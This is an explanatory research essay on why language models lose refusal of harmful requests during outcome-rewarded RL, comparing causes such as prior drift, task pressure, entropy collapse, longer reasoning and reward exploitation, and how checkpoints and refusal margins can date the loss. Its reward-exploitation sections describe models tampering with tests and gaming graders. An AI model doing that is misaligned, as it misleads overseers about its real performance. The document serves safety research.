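# When Refusal Is Lost During Outcome-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning: Evidence from Training Checkpoints

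## Refusal, outcome-rewarded training and saved checkpoints

Developers train language models to refuse requests that the developers consider harmful, such as requests for help making a weapon. Later training can weaken this refusal, including reinforcement learning (RL) that rewards only the final result, such as a correct answer to a maths problem or a program that passes its tests. Some models give more harmful answers after this kind of training, while others stay about as safe as before, and the reasons are disputed. One source of evidence about the reasons is when refusal weakened, which developers can find by saving copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and testing each one.

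### How a model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. This base model continues whatever text it receives and has no settled habit of answering or declining. It acquires that habit in post-training, which Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides into three kinds of work: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers; preference training, which makes the model more likely to give responses that people or other models prefer; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the result.

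Models usually learn to refuse during SFT, from harmful prompts paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains why a limited set of these pairs can teach a model to refuse requests outside the set. Training on one harmful prompt changes the weights, which also affects the model's responses to any other prompt that would change the weights in a similar way. Harmful prompts are similar in this way, so refusal spreads among them. It also spreads to harmless prompts that look harmful. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, the measured similarity between these prompts and harmful ones was high throughout safety training. Lambert gives the example of an early chat model that declined to explain how to kill a Linux process, on the grounds that it should not help harm living beings.

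Preference training then adjusts which requests the model refuses. Human or automated raters mark a refusal as the better response to a harmful request and a useful answer as the better response to a harmless one. The model learns from these comparisons through RL or through a direct method such as DPO (direct preference optimisation), which needs no separate reward model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained refusal into three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters by three methods and found that the method, as well as the data, changed how the model computes a refusal. Two models with the same refusal rate may therefore differ in how easily later training changes that rate.

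The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Many studies instead report a related measure, such as the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) uses an unsafe rate, the share of responses that a judge model labels unsafe. Neither measure is simply 100% minus the refusal rate, because a model can ramble or reach its length limit before it answers, and so neither refuse nor help. It can also write out harmful details in its visible reasoning and then refuse in its final answer, which is why Latif and colleagues score the two parts separately.

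### What outcome-rewarded RL does at each step

Most runs in this literature use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a close variant. In each step, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and a checker gives each answer a reward, commonly 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average and turns the difference into an advantage, a number that sets how strongly to raise or lower that answer's probability. It then updates the weights and moves on to fresh samples.

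*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines the advantage as the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers to a maths problem are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, whether or not that token affected the result. If only one of the eight answers were correct, it would get about +2.65. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no learning signal, as *Learning Beyond What You Sample* (2026) notes. For this reason, according to Lambert, many developers select problems that the starting model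 solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

Developers may add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, write the full objective as the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert lists several reasoning models whose developers dropped the penalty, partly because they were training for longer and wanted the model to explore further.

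### Why refusal is exposed

The prompts in such a run are typically maths problems or coding tasks. None are harmful requests, so the model never refuses one during training, and losing that behaviour would not lower its reward. Leaving harmful requests out is a design choice. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes harmful prompts in the RL training set, rewards safe answers to them, and scores harmless prompts separately so that the model does not refuse too much. In that kind of run, a loss of refusal would lower the reward.

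However, a lack of reward does not by itself change a model's behaviour. Cho and colleagues show that, in the ideal solution of the objective above, the probability of each kind of answer is its starting probability multiplied by exp(success rate / β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If every answer to a harmful prompt earns zero, the multiplier is the same for all of them and the starting behaviour does not change. They also prove, more generally, that safety holds steady if safety and success are statistically independent. When they tested models before and after training on maths or code, they found no average rise in harmful answers.

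The weak point of that argument is that it treats the model as free to settle each prompt separately. A real network answers every prompt with the same weights. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, work out the consequence for pairs of maths or coding prompts. Let p(x) be the probability of success on prompt x. A small update of size η that improves p(x) changes the success probability on another prompt x′ by approximately

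η × ⟨∇p(x), ∇p(x′)⟩,

where the bracket is the inner product of the two gradients, a measure of how far the two prompts pull the weights in the same direction. If it is negative, progress on one prompt sets the other back. The derivation is a first-order expansion, and it goes through unchanged if the second quantity is the probability of refusing a harmful request. Whether the inner product is then positive, negative or close to zero is an empirical matter, and it may change as training goes on.

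The pushes from a group's answers need not cancel out, even though their advantages sum to zero (2 × 1.73 against 6 × 0.58 in the example), because each answer moves the weights in its own direction. *Harmony in Diversity* (2026) shows that centring the advantages does not remove the effect on other prompts. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) makes the related point that the probabilities of answers the model never samples can shift through the shared weights, with no reward term to steer the shift. Refusals of harmful requests are among these answers. The KL penalty is only a partial safeguard, because the algorithm computes it on the sampled answers to training prompts. It keeps the model near its starting behaviour on maths but restrains its behaviour on harmful requests only indirectly.

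### What developers log during a run

Three quantities come up repeatedly in explanations of lost refusal, and training software can record all of them at little extra cost.

KL divergence measures how far training has moved the model's output distribution from the starting model's. To estimate it, the software samples many answers to a set of prompts from the current model. For each answer, it subtracts the log-probability under the starting model from the log-probability under the current model, then averages the differences. A divergence of zero means that the two models have the same output distribution on those prompts.

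Entropy measures the randomness of the model's next-token choices. In natural-log units, it is 0.69 at a position where two tokens are equally likely, and about 0.06 where one token has 99% of the probability and another has 1%. Entropy normally falls somewhat as a model settles on methods that work. Entropy collapse is a steep fall, after which the eight answers in a group look much alike. Groups then tend to be all correct or all incorrect, and learning stalls.

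Reasoning length is the number of tokens the model writes before its final answer. Lambert notes that heavy RL training often lengthens responses, and that this increase accompanies better performance.

All three normally describe the model's behaviour on the training prompts. A log can show a sharp fall in entropy on maths without recording entropy on harmful requests, and it includes a refusal rate only if someone has set up a test for refusal.

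### Four timing patterns and the candidate causes

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at a given training step. Suppose a model's refusal rate falls from 95% to 60% over a run of 1,000 steps. The invented figures below show four ways this could happen.

| Pattern | Step 0 | Step 50 | Step 250 | Step 500 | Step 550 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early and sudden | 95% | 62% | 61% | 61% | 60% | 60% |
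| Gradual | 95% | 93% | 86% | 78% | 76% | 60% |
| With a capability jump (steps 500 to 550) | 95% | 95% | 94% | 94% | 62% | 60% |
| With entropy collapse (steps 50 to 250) | 95% | 94% | 63% | 61% | 61% | 60% |

The early and gradual patterns concern only the shape of the refusal curve. The other two also depend on a second curve, either accuracy on the training task or entropy, that changes at the same time. The patterns can overlap. If entropy collapsed within the first 50 steps, an early, sudden loss of refusal would fit both the early pattern and the entropy pattern, and the timing in that one run would not be enough to tell which description mattered.

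Several causes are in play, and each has its own implications for timing:

- Prior drift: refusal weakens as a by-product of general movement away from the starting model, with no specific pressure against it.
- Pressure to complete the task: a non-answer to a maths problem earns zero, and the resulting push against declining carries over to harmful requests.
- Reward exploitation: the model finds a way to earn reward that the designers did not intend, such as tampering with tests, and the misconduct spreads to other behaviour.
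- Loss of diversity: as probability concentrates on a few ways of responding, refusals get squeezed out.
- Longer reasoning: the model writes more before it answers, and the extra text leads it away from a refusal it would otherwise have given at once.
- Greater skill: the model complies no more often than before, but its harmful answers become competent enough for a judge to count them.

Latif and colleagues say the tension between completing tasks and refusing is plausible, but that they have not identified it as the cause in the models they tested. The greater-skill explanation is the only one that does not require refusal itself to change, which is one reason to keep the refusal rate separate from the attack success rate.

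### Why the first and last models are not enough

In the table, the first column has the same value in every row, and so does the last. A study that tested the model only before and after training would therefore record a loss of 35 points in all four cases. It would also miss a loss that later training had reversed.

Published models add a further difficulty, because several stages of training often lie between the two that a study compares. Checkpoints from the separate stages are available for OLMo 3, an open model family, and the *Olmo 3* (2025) report gives safety scores after SFT, after DPO and for the final model. Latif and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter versions on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. For the Instruct branch, the unsafe rate in final answers was 39.0% for the base model, 3.0% after SFT and 3.9% after the final RL stage. Comparing the base and final models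 shows that post-training made the model much safer, but doesn't isolate the effect of RL. The unsafe rate rose during DPO and RL then partly reversed the rise, so someone who compared only the SFT and final models might wrongly blame RL for a small deterioration. With one response per prompt and one released model per stage, the 0.9-point gap is weak evidence of a real change, but the example shows how an endpoint comparison can attribute a change to the wrong stage.

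Examining the starting model closely does not settle the question either. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) followed Qwen models of 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters whose measured gap in harmful exploitation was zero when RL began, but which had diverged substantially by the end of training. The paper measured exploitation, not refusal, but the same difficulty applies to refusal.

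A series of checkpoints can show how a change developed, but only as finely as the checkpoints are spaced. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested its models every 25 training iterations and found that one form of exploitation grew during training. With a weak grader on medical questions, the share of newly credited items that did not deserve credit started near 39% and had risen by about 25 percentage points at the final checkpoint. A change that began and finished between two neighbouring checkpoints would still look like a single step. Dense checkpointing means saving and testing enough copies to date a change to within a small part of the run, and especially to find its onset, the first point at which a measure departs from its starting level by more than noise. Locating an onset also requires enough prompts to keep the noise small, and a continuous measure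 that underlies the refusal rate helps, such as the refusal margin (the log-odds of refusing against complying). Storage is manageable for small models. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes per copy, so 40 copies fit in 560 gigabytes. Each copy must then be tested on the whole set of harmful prompts, preferably several times, and a second run with a different random seed doubles both the storage and the testing.

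## What each explanation predicts about timing

A series of checkpoints can help identify a cause only if the candidate causes predict different refusal curves. Researchers who propose a cause seldom say when refusal should fall, so most of the curves below come from simplified models of training. The numbers in the worked examples are invented, while measured figures appear with the name of their study.

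### Reward and safety at the end of training

Cho and colleagues give the most explicit theory of how outcome-rewarded RL affects safety. They treat each answer as a draw in two stages: the model first picks a path r (roughly, a way of going about the answer) and then writes tokens along it. They assume that each path has a fixed chance of success, g(r), and a fixed chance of being safe, s(r), so training changes only how often the model takes each path. The ideal solution then gives each path the weight w(r) = exp(g(r)/β). Their second theorem limits how far average safety can then move:

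|change in E[s]| ≤ |Cov(s, w)| / E[w],

where the covariance and the mean run over the starting model's paths. Their proof in fact gives an equality, so the sign matters too. Safety falls if the more successful paths tend to be the less safe ones, and rises if they tend to be safer. Independence of safety and success is the special case of zero covariance.

When independence fails, they offer a looser limit, the square root of the χ² divergence between the final and starting distributions (the average squared relative change in path probabilities). This limit is often too loose to be useful. Suppose each path either always succeeds or always fails, and the starting model solves a problem 20% of the time. A final model that always succeeds has made the correct paths five times as likely, which gives a χ² divergence of 0.2 × 25 − 1 = 4 and a limit of 2. Safety is a probability and cannot change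 by more than 1, so this limit allows any change in safety. For a final model like this one, the limit is below 1 only on problems that the starting model already solves more than half the time.

Harmful requests are a more serious difficulty because the objective has no unique optimum on them. The run averages both the reward and the KL penalty over training prompts, which never include harmful requests, so two models that behave identically on maths and differently on harmful requests get the same score. Cho and colleagues justify independence partly by arguing that a well-designed reward is zero outside the targeted tasks, but zero reward would hold behaviour on harmful requests steady only if the run applied the objective to them.

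The theorem also describes an end state that a real run may never approach. Cho and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter model and 0.001 for their 32-billion-parameter model. At the smaller value, a path that always succeeds gets e^10,000 times the weight of a path that always fails, so the ideal solution puts practically all its probability on the most successful paths. Cho and colleagues stopped training early, and a model at step 200 of such a run could be far from that solution.

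### From the end state to the path

The same formula can describe the route if the reweighting grows in strength as training proceeds. Let

p_τ(r) ∝ p_ref(r) · exp(τ · g(r)),

with τ rising from 0 at the start to 1/β at the optimum. The log-probability of each path then changes at the rate g(r) − E[g]. Paths that do better than average gain and the others lose. Multiplying by s(r) and averaging gives the rate at which safety moves, and doing the same with g(r) gives the rate for reward:

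dE[s]/dτ = Cov(s, g) and dE[g]/dτ = Var(g).

Dividing the first by the second removes τ:

dE[s]/dE[g] = Cov(s, g) / Var(g).

The right-hand side is the slope from an ordinary regression of safety on reward, across the current model's paths. It measures how much safety changes per unit of reward. If all paths earn the same reward, neither safety nor reward changes. Researchers can estimate the slope at any checkpoint by sampling answers to a prompt and scoring each for reward and safety.

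How closely GRPO follows this path is another matter, but there is some support for it. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analysed an idealised GRPO with 0/1 rewards, a KL penalty, no clipping of updates and a model able to represent any distribution. Every successive model in that analysis is the starting model reweighted by reward alone. All correct answers to a prompt gain by one common factor and all wrong answers lose by another, so the mix within each group stays as it was at the start. If P is the success rate, s⁺ the safety of correct answers and s⁻ the safety of wrong ones, then

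E[s] = P · s⁺ + (1 − P) · s⁻.

Safety on a given prompt is then a linear function of the success rate. Plotted against training steps, it has the same shape as the reward curve, turned upside down if the slope is negative, so safety and reward change gradually or suddenly together.

Mroueh's analysis predicts which quantities should move together and in what proportion, but not at which training step, because each of its iterations solves an optimisation problem completely, whereas a real run takes many small gradient steps.

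### Pressure to complete the task

Suppose a model answers a maths problem correctly 30% of the time, wrongly 50% of the time, and declines or gives no answer the other 20%. Non-answers then make up none of the successes and two-sevenths of the failures. Under the straight-line rule, they fall to about 11% of responses when success reaches 60%, and to about 3% when it reaches 90%.

Declining a training prompt lowers reward, so training pushes the model to decline less. The gradient inner product from Barakat and colleagues measures how much of that push carries over to harmful requests. If the inner product stays fairly steady during a run, refusal of harmful requests should fall while non-answers to training prompts are disappearing, and level off once they are gone.

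GRPO's advantages give a slightly more specific prediction about timing. In Mroueh's formula, a failed answer gets an advantage of −√(P/(1 − P)), which is −0.5 on a problem the model solves 20% of the time and −2 on one it solves 80% of the time. Each non-answer is therefore penalized more as the model improves, but there are fewer of them. Multiplying the size of the penalty by the failure rate gives a total push proportional to √(P(1 − P)), which is largest at 50% success and falls to a fifth of its maximum at 99%. Problems of middling difficulty should therefore cause most of the loss of refusal, and there should be little further loss once a run's problems are nearly all solved.

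If a model hardly ever declines maths problems at the start, this pressure should be weak and have little effect on its refusal of harmful requests. The non-answer rate on training prompts is therefore worth logging alongside the reward. If that rate is already close to zero at step 0 and refusal of harmful requests still falls by 30 points, that is strong evidence against the explanation.

A flat reward curve can hide changes in the model. If the model improves on half the problems and gets worse on the other half, average reward stays flat while the weights change a good deal. The prediction that refusal changes when reward changes applies prompt by prompt, so researchers should check it on groups of prompts before they count a plateau as evidence.

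### Prior drift

If prior drift is the cause, the refusal curve should depend more on distance from the starting model than on reward or the number of training steps. Several groups have tested whether KL divergence, the usual measure of that distance, predicts forgetting, the loss of skills the model had before the new training.

The strongest support comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which found that the KL divergence on the new task's prompts predicted forgetting regardless of the training method. The fit was best, with an R² of 0.96, in a toy problem where a three-layer network learned to tell odd digits from even ones while the researchers tracked how well it still classified pictures of clothing. Measures of how far the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less well there, with R² values of 0.34 to 0.58. In the language-model runs, which trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct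 on maths, science questions or tool use, the R² for KL divergence was 0.71. The researchers scored forgetting in these runs on general benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, instruction following and coding, and did not measure refusal.

Their KL divergence also averages over the starting model's answers, while training software commonly logs the reverse direction, which averages over the trained model's answers. In the toy network, the direction made little difference (0.96 against 0.93).

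A side result from the toy network was that the individual training steps that changed the KL divergence most also tended to point in the direction that increases forgetting. If refusal behaves the same way, most of the loss should occur when the KL divergence changes fastest.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a much looser relationship. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27 for a straight-line fit). Shenfeld and colleagues fitted quadratic curves, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The relationship was also less monotonic between two kinds of SFT. A small Qwen model that imitated its own correct answers to knowledge questions lost 14.0 points on other tasks at a KL divergence of 3.0, while a small Llama model trained by GRPO on an arithmetic game reached a KL divergence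 of 70.6 and lost no points on other tasks.

Much of the overall correlation seems to reflect the gap between SFT and RL. Chen and colleagues report both KL divergence and forgetting for six GRPO runs, and the correlation across those runs is about −0.65. This is weak evidence, since no run lost more than 1.6 points and noise could easily produce the pattern. But the study offers no evidence that KL divergence predicts forgetting within RL, which a timing argument needs. Chen and colleagues included two safety sets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, among the older tasks, so their study bears more directly on refusal than *RL's Razor* does. However, they averaged these sets with the rest, so the study does not isolate refusal.

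*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) covers fine-tuning on new facts, not RL. In its experiments, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting ranged from +0.54 to −0.55, depending on the model, the dataset and the skill tested. Another of its results fits prior drift better. Further training did the most damage to the skills that post-training had improved most, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.98 across four models, as if each model were sliding back towards its pretrained state. Refusal is one such skill, so it may be more exposed to drift than general knowledge is.

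Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, offer a reason for the mixed results. They argue that KL divergence on the new task can stand in for forgetting only when the new and old prompts are similar, and they prove a limit based on the old prompts instead. Applied to refusal, with a score of 1 for refusing and 0 for anything else, it becomes

|change in refusal rate| ≤ √(KL/2),

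where the KL divergence covers whole answers to harmful prompts, sampled from the starting model. A divergence of 0.02 allows a change of at most 10 percentage points. The same figure measured on maths prompts guarantees nothing about refusal. Their experiments used vision-language models and did not test refusal.

This suggests measuring drift on harmful prompts, although refusal and KL divergence on those prompts will change together whatever the cause, because switching from refusing to complying changes the output distribution. A fairer test of general drift would also measure KL divergence on unrelated harmless prompts, such as ordinary conversation. Prior drift predicts that this divergence will change too.

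As for the shape of the curve, a formula in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) gives the smallest KL divergence that a model needs to raise its success rate from z to α:

z · ln(z/α) + (1 − z) · ln((1 − z)/(1 − α)).

The model reaches this minimum by keeping the mix of responses fixed within successes and within failures, as in Mroueh's analysis. Starting from 20% success, the minimum is 0.09 at 40%, 0.33 at 60%, 0.83 at 80% and 1.91 at 95%. The first 20 points add very little drift, while the 15 points from 80% to 95% add more than all the earlier gains combined. If refusal loss is proportional to KL divergence, it should therefore lag behind accuracy, whereas under the task-pressure explanation it should move roughly in proportion to accuracy. Real runs drift further than the minimum, so the lag is only a tendency.

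Other theoretical work also suggests a slow start, or almost no loss. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) models KL-regularised RL whose target explicitly includes the old behaviour. In that model, training disturbs the old behaviour by an exponentially small amount when old and new behaviour are well separated, so the refusal curve would be practically flat. In a simulation, however, Chen and colleagues found that RL began to cause forgetting when they placed the new target far from anything the model already did.

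Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, derived a curve for how safety itself declines during fine-tuning. They suppose that safety depends on a small set of directions in the weights, and that the first fine-tuning steps barely move the weights along those directions before the path of training curves into them. Displacement along those directions grows with the square of training time, and damage to safety grows with the square of displacement, so the damage grows with the fourth power of time. If that held for a whole run, 6% of the damage would occur in the first half and 59% in the final fifth. If the first steps already move the weights along those directions, damage grows with the square of time instead, and a quarter of it occurs in the first half.

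When checkpoints are far apart, a fourth-power curve could easily look like a sudden collapse, and Springer and colleagues argue that apparently sudden failures are smooth curves of this kind. The result may not carry over to RL, because the derivation covers early training on a fixed loss, while in RL the samples change as the model does. Their experiments used SFT on two small models and tested whether overlap with the sensitive directions predicted harmfulness, but did not test the shape of the curve over time.

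If drift is the cause, refusal should decline smoothly, slowly at first, and keep declining for as long as the model keeps changing, even after reward has levelled off. An early, sudden loss would fit this explanation only if KL divergence also jumped early, which a high learning rate could cause.

### Loss of diversity

Unlike reweighting by reward alone, ordinary gradient steps favour some correct answers over others. If each possible answer has its own adjustable score, the update changes that score at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. A correct answer that is already common therefore gains faster than a rare one, so probability concentrates on the methods the model already uses most, and entropy falls. The explanation under test is that this sharpening extends to harmful requests, making the model more likely to respond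 in whatever way it already tended to.

Cubing the odds gives a simple picture of the effect. A request that the model refuses 70% of the time has odds of 2.33 to 1 in favour of refusal. Cubed, these become 12.7 to 1, or 93%. A request that it refuses 40% of the time goes from odds of 0.67 to 0.30, or 23%. The average depends on the mixture:

- With equal numbers of both kinds of request, average refusal rises from 55% to 58%.
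- If three-quarters of the requests start at 40%, it falls from 47.5% to about 40%.
- If three-quarters start at 70%, it rises from 62.5% to about 75%.

So falling entropy alone does not predict falling refusal. If a well-trained model refuses most harmful requests 95% of the time, sharpening alone should make it slightly safer. Sharpening reduces refusals only on prompts where refusing was already the less likely response, which may include many jailbreak prompts (requests disguised or reworded to get past a model's refusal).

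The clearer sign is in the refusal rates for individual prompts, which should move towards either 0% or 100% when entropy on harmful prompts falls. Testers can see this only if they sample several responses to each prompt.

If training only raises every next-token distribution to a higher power, the most likely token stays the same. Greedy decoding, which always picks that token, would then give the same answers before and after training, and so the same refusal rate. If the refusal rate falls under greedy decoding, training has changed which tokens are most likely.

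Lowering the sampling temperature produces the same kind of sharpening without any training. Cho and colleagues tested their 32-billion-parameter RL model at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 and found harmfulness scores at least as high at the lower settings. The test covered only one model and measured harmfulness instead of refusal rate, but it gives no reason to expect sharpening to be harmless in general.

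### Longer reasoning

Suppose a model starts every response to a harmful request on course to refuse, and has a constant 2% chance of abandoning the refusal in each 100 tokens of reasoning. The share that still ends in refusal after L tokens is 0.98^(L/100):

- 90% at 500 tokens
- 67% at 2,000 tokens
- 20% at 8,000 tokens.

This can happen without any change in the model's attitude to harmful requests. If RL lengthens its reasoning from 500 to 8,000 tokens over a run, the refusal rate falls by 70 percentage points even though the 2% chance stays constant. The refusal rate should fall as reasoning gets longer, suddenly if the lengthening is sudden, and its logarithm should decrease linearly with length.

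The constant chance is a strong assumption. The first hundred tokens might determine whether a model refuses, in which case later reasoning makes no difference. A model might also return to refusal after abandoning it. If a response that has abandoned refusal has a 3% chance of returning to it in each 100 tokens, the refusal rate is about 91% at 500 tokens and 74% at 2,000, and then levels off near 60%. With a high enough chance of return, longer reasoning lowers the refusal rate very little.

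Changing the length of the reasoning directly is a better test of which version is right than comparing long and short responses from a single checkpoint. The comparison does not settle the question because planning a harmful answer takes more tokens than declining, so compliance may cause the length. If length is the cause, cutting a late checkpoint's reasoning to 500 tokens should restore most of the lost refusal, and making an early checkpoint reason for longer should reduce refusal. The relevant length is again that on harmful prompts, which may grow much less than the length on maths problems.

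### Reward exploitation

RL can only reinforce behaviour that the model has produced and the checker has rewarded. If refusal weakens because learning to exploit the reward leads to wider misconduct, it should therefore start to weaken no earlier than the first rewarded exploits. The other explanations predict a less strict order of events.

The gap between the first exploit and a visible effect could be long. Suppose a model tampers with its tests in one answer out of 10,000, and the run samples 512 answers per step. The first exploit appears after about 20 steps on average. On the reweighting path, the odds of a rewarded strategy grow exponentially. If they double every 10 steps after that, exploits reach 1% of answers about 67 steps later, 50% after 133 and 99% after 199. In a plot, exploitation would seem absent for a long time and then take over within a few dozen steps. Refusal would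 probably fall during or after this rapid rise, since a handful of exploits among thousands of honest answers changes the weights very little.

A legitimate skill that starts out rare follows the same S-shaped curve as exploitation, so we cannot tell exploitation from a real jump in ability using the reward log alone. Hidden tests can help because the model cannot tamper with them, so only real skill improves its score.

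To use the ordering as evidence, researchers need a detector that catches rare exploits. If the detector misses exploits until they appear in 5% of answers, refusal could seem to fall first when it actually fell second. If refusal drops well before a careful search of the training answers finds any exploit, that would be strong evidence against this cause. Finding exploits first would be weaker evidence for it, because a third factor, such as a rise in KL divergence, could cause both.

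### Greater skill

The last explanation predicts no change in the refusal rate. Suppose a model complies with 30% of harmful requests, and 40% of its compliant answers are good enough for a judge to count them as harmful. The attack success rate is then 12%. If training raises that 40% to 80%, the attack success rate doubles to 24% while the refusal rate stays at 70%. The attack success rate should rise when the model becomes more competent in the subject of the harmful requests, which may happen later than its improvement in maths or not at all.

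### The predictions compared

Several of these curves can look the same when plotted only against training steps. A jump in reward, a burst of exploitation and a sudden lengthening of reasoning could each produce a sudden fall in refusal. More than one cause may also operate in the same run. In that case, an observation in the last column shows that a cause is not sufficient, but the cause may still have contributed.

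| Cause | Predicted refusal curve | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to complete the task | Falls roughly in proportion as reward rises; levels off when non-answers to training prompts disappear | Refusal falls while reward is flat on every group of prompts, or when the model gave almost no non-answers to begin with |
| Prior drift | Smooth, with a slow start; lags behind accuracy and continues while KL divergence grows | Refusal drops sharply with no matching rise in KL divergence, or recovers while KL divergence is still growing |
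| Loss of diversity | Changes when entropy on harmful prompts falls; prompts split towards 0% and 100%, and the average may rise or fall | Refusal falls on prompts that the starting model usually refused, or falls under greedy decoding |
| Longer reasoning | Follows reasoning length on harmful prompts; the logarithm of the refusal rate falls in a straight line with length | Refusal stays low when testers cut a late checkpoint's reasoning to its original length |
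| Reward exploitation | Flat until the first rewarded exploits; falls during or after their steep rise | Refusal falls before a sensitive detector finds any exploit |
| Greater skill | Flat refusal rate, while the attack success rate rises with competence | The refusal rate itself falls |

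## How to tell a sudden loss from a gradual one

Several of these explanations differ mainly in whether refusal falls gradually or suddenly. That is hard to judge from a plot of the refusal rate, because a steady change in the model, noise, or widely spaced checkpoints can each produce a steep curve.

### The refusal rate and the refusal margin

If a model refuses a prompt with probability p, the refusal margin, or log-odds, is ln(p / (1 − p)). It is 2.2 at 90% refusal, 0 at 50% and −2.2 at 10%, and unlike the rate it has no floor or ceiling. Suppose training lowers the margin by exactly 1 in every unit of training, such as 100 steps. The refusal rate then falls as follows:

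| Units of training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting at 90% | 90% | 77% | 55% | 31% | 14% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Starting at 99% | 99% | 97% | 93% | 83% | 64% | 40% | 20% | 8% |

The margin falls in a straight line in both rows, but when plotted, the refusal rate of the model that starts at 99% appears to drop suddenly. The rate falls 6 points in the first two units and 43 points between units 3 and 5. A small change in the margin changes the refusal rate, p, by about p(1 − p) times as much, so a 0.1 drop in the margin lowers the rate by about 0.1 points at 99% refusal, 0.9 points at 90% and 2.5 points at 50%.

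Greedy decoding can make the curve steeper still. The model then refuses a prompt roughly whenever the prompt's margin is above zero, so each prompt switches from refusal to compliance all at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which a pass/fail score can change sharply while the underlying quantity changes smoothly. The steepness of the overall curve depends on how similar the prompts are. If their margins follow a normal distribution with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and all fall by 1 per unit, the greedy refusal rate is 98% after two units, 84% after three, 50% after four and 16% after five. With a standard deviation of 4, the same drift lowers the rate almost linearly from 84% to 50% over four units. A test made up of similar, blunt requests may therefore show a sudden loss of refusal when a more varied test shows a gradual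 one.

Like average reward, an average refusal rate can hide opposite changes in different groups of prompts. If a model gradually refuses more blunt requests and fewer jailbreak prompts, the overall rate can stay flat until the model refuses every blunt request, and only then start to fall.

Researchers have similarly disputed whether large models gain abilities suddenly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many apparent jumps come from pass/fail scoring and disappear on continuous measures. They accepted that some jumps could be real, according to the summary of their work in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice benchmarks and found a turning point in performance that remained when it replaced accuracy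 with the probability of the correct choice. If the refusal margin itself drops within a short stretch of training, the steepness does not come from converting log-odds into a rate.

The margin can also show the start of a loss earlier than the refusal rate does. A fall in the refusal rate from 99.9% to 97% looks negligible, but it halves the margin from 6.9 to 3.5.

### Estimating the margin

The estimate that needs the least computation uses only the first token of the response. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that each model tends to begin refusals with a few set phrases, such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". They add up the probabilities of the tokens that begin those phrases and take the log-odds of the sum. If "I" has a probability of 0.90 and "As" has 0.05, the sum is 0.95 and the margin is ln(0.95 / 0.05), or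 about 2.9. This takes one pass through the model per prompt and needs no judge. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) uses a similar shortcut because the full probability of refusal takes too long to compute.

The shortcut only works if the chosen tokens mark refusals. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) checked this by sampling 10 responses per prompt from Llama-3.1-8B and 8 from Qwen3-8B. The tokens opened the large majority of refusals and almost none of the compliant answers. A longer phrase is not necessarily better. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the log-probability of "I can't", which accounted for about 88% of refusals. Even so, the score separated refusals from other responses only moderately well. Its AUROC was 0.764, so a randomly chosen refusal scored higher than a randomly chosen non-refusal about 76% of the time.

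The word that marks a refusal, such as "cannot", may come well after the first token. In ten refusals from Qwen2.5-7B that *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examined, "sorry" was the third token and a word like "cannot" was the seventh. Testers can instead add up the probabilities of whole refusal phrases, as *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) does. That sum favours short phrases, since every extra token lowers a phrase's probability. The bias matters less when testers compare checkpoints of one model using a fixed list of phrases.

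A greater danger is that the model's wording changes during training. If RL leads a model to open its refusals with "This request" instead of "I", the first-token margin collapses even though the model refuses as often as before. Testers therefore need to repeat the check on full responses at several checkpoints, including the last one.

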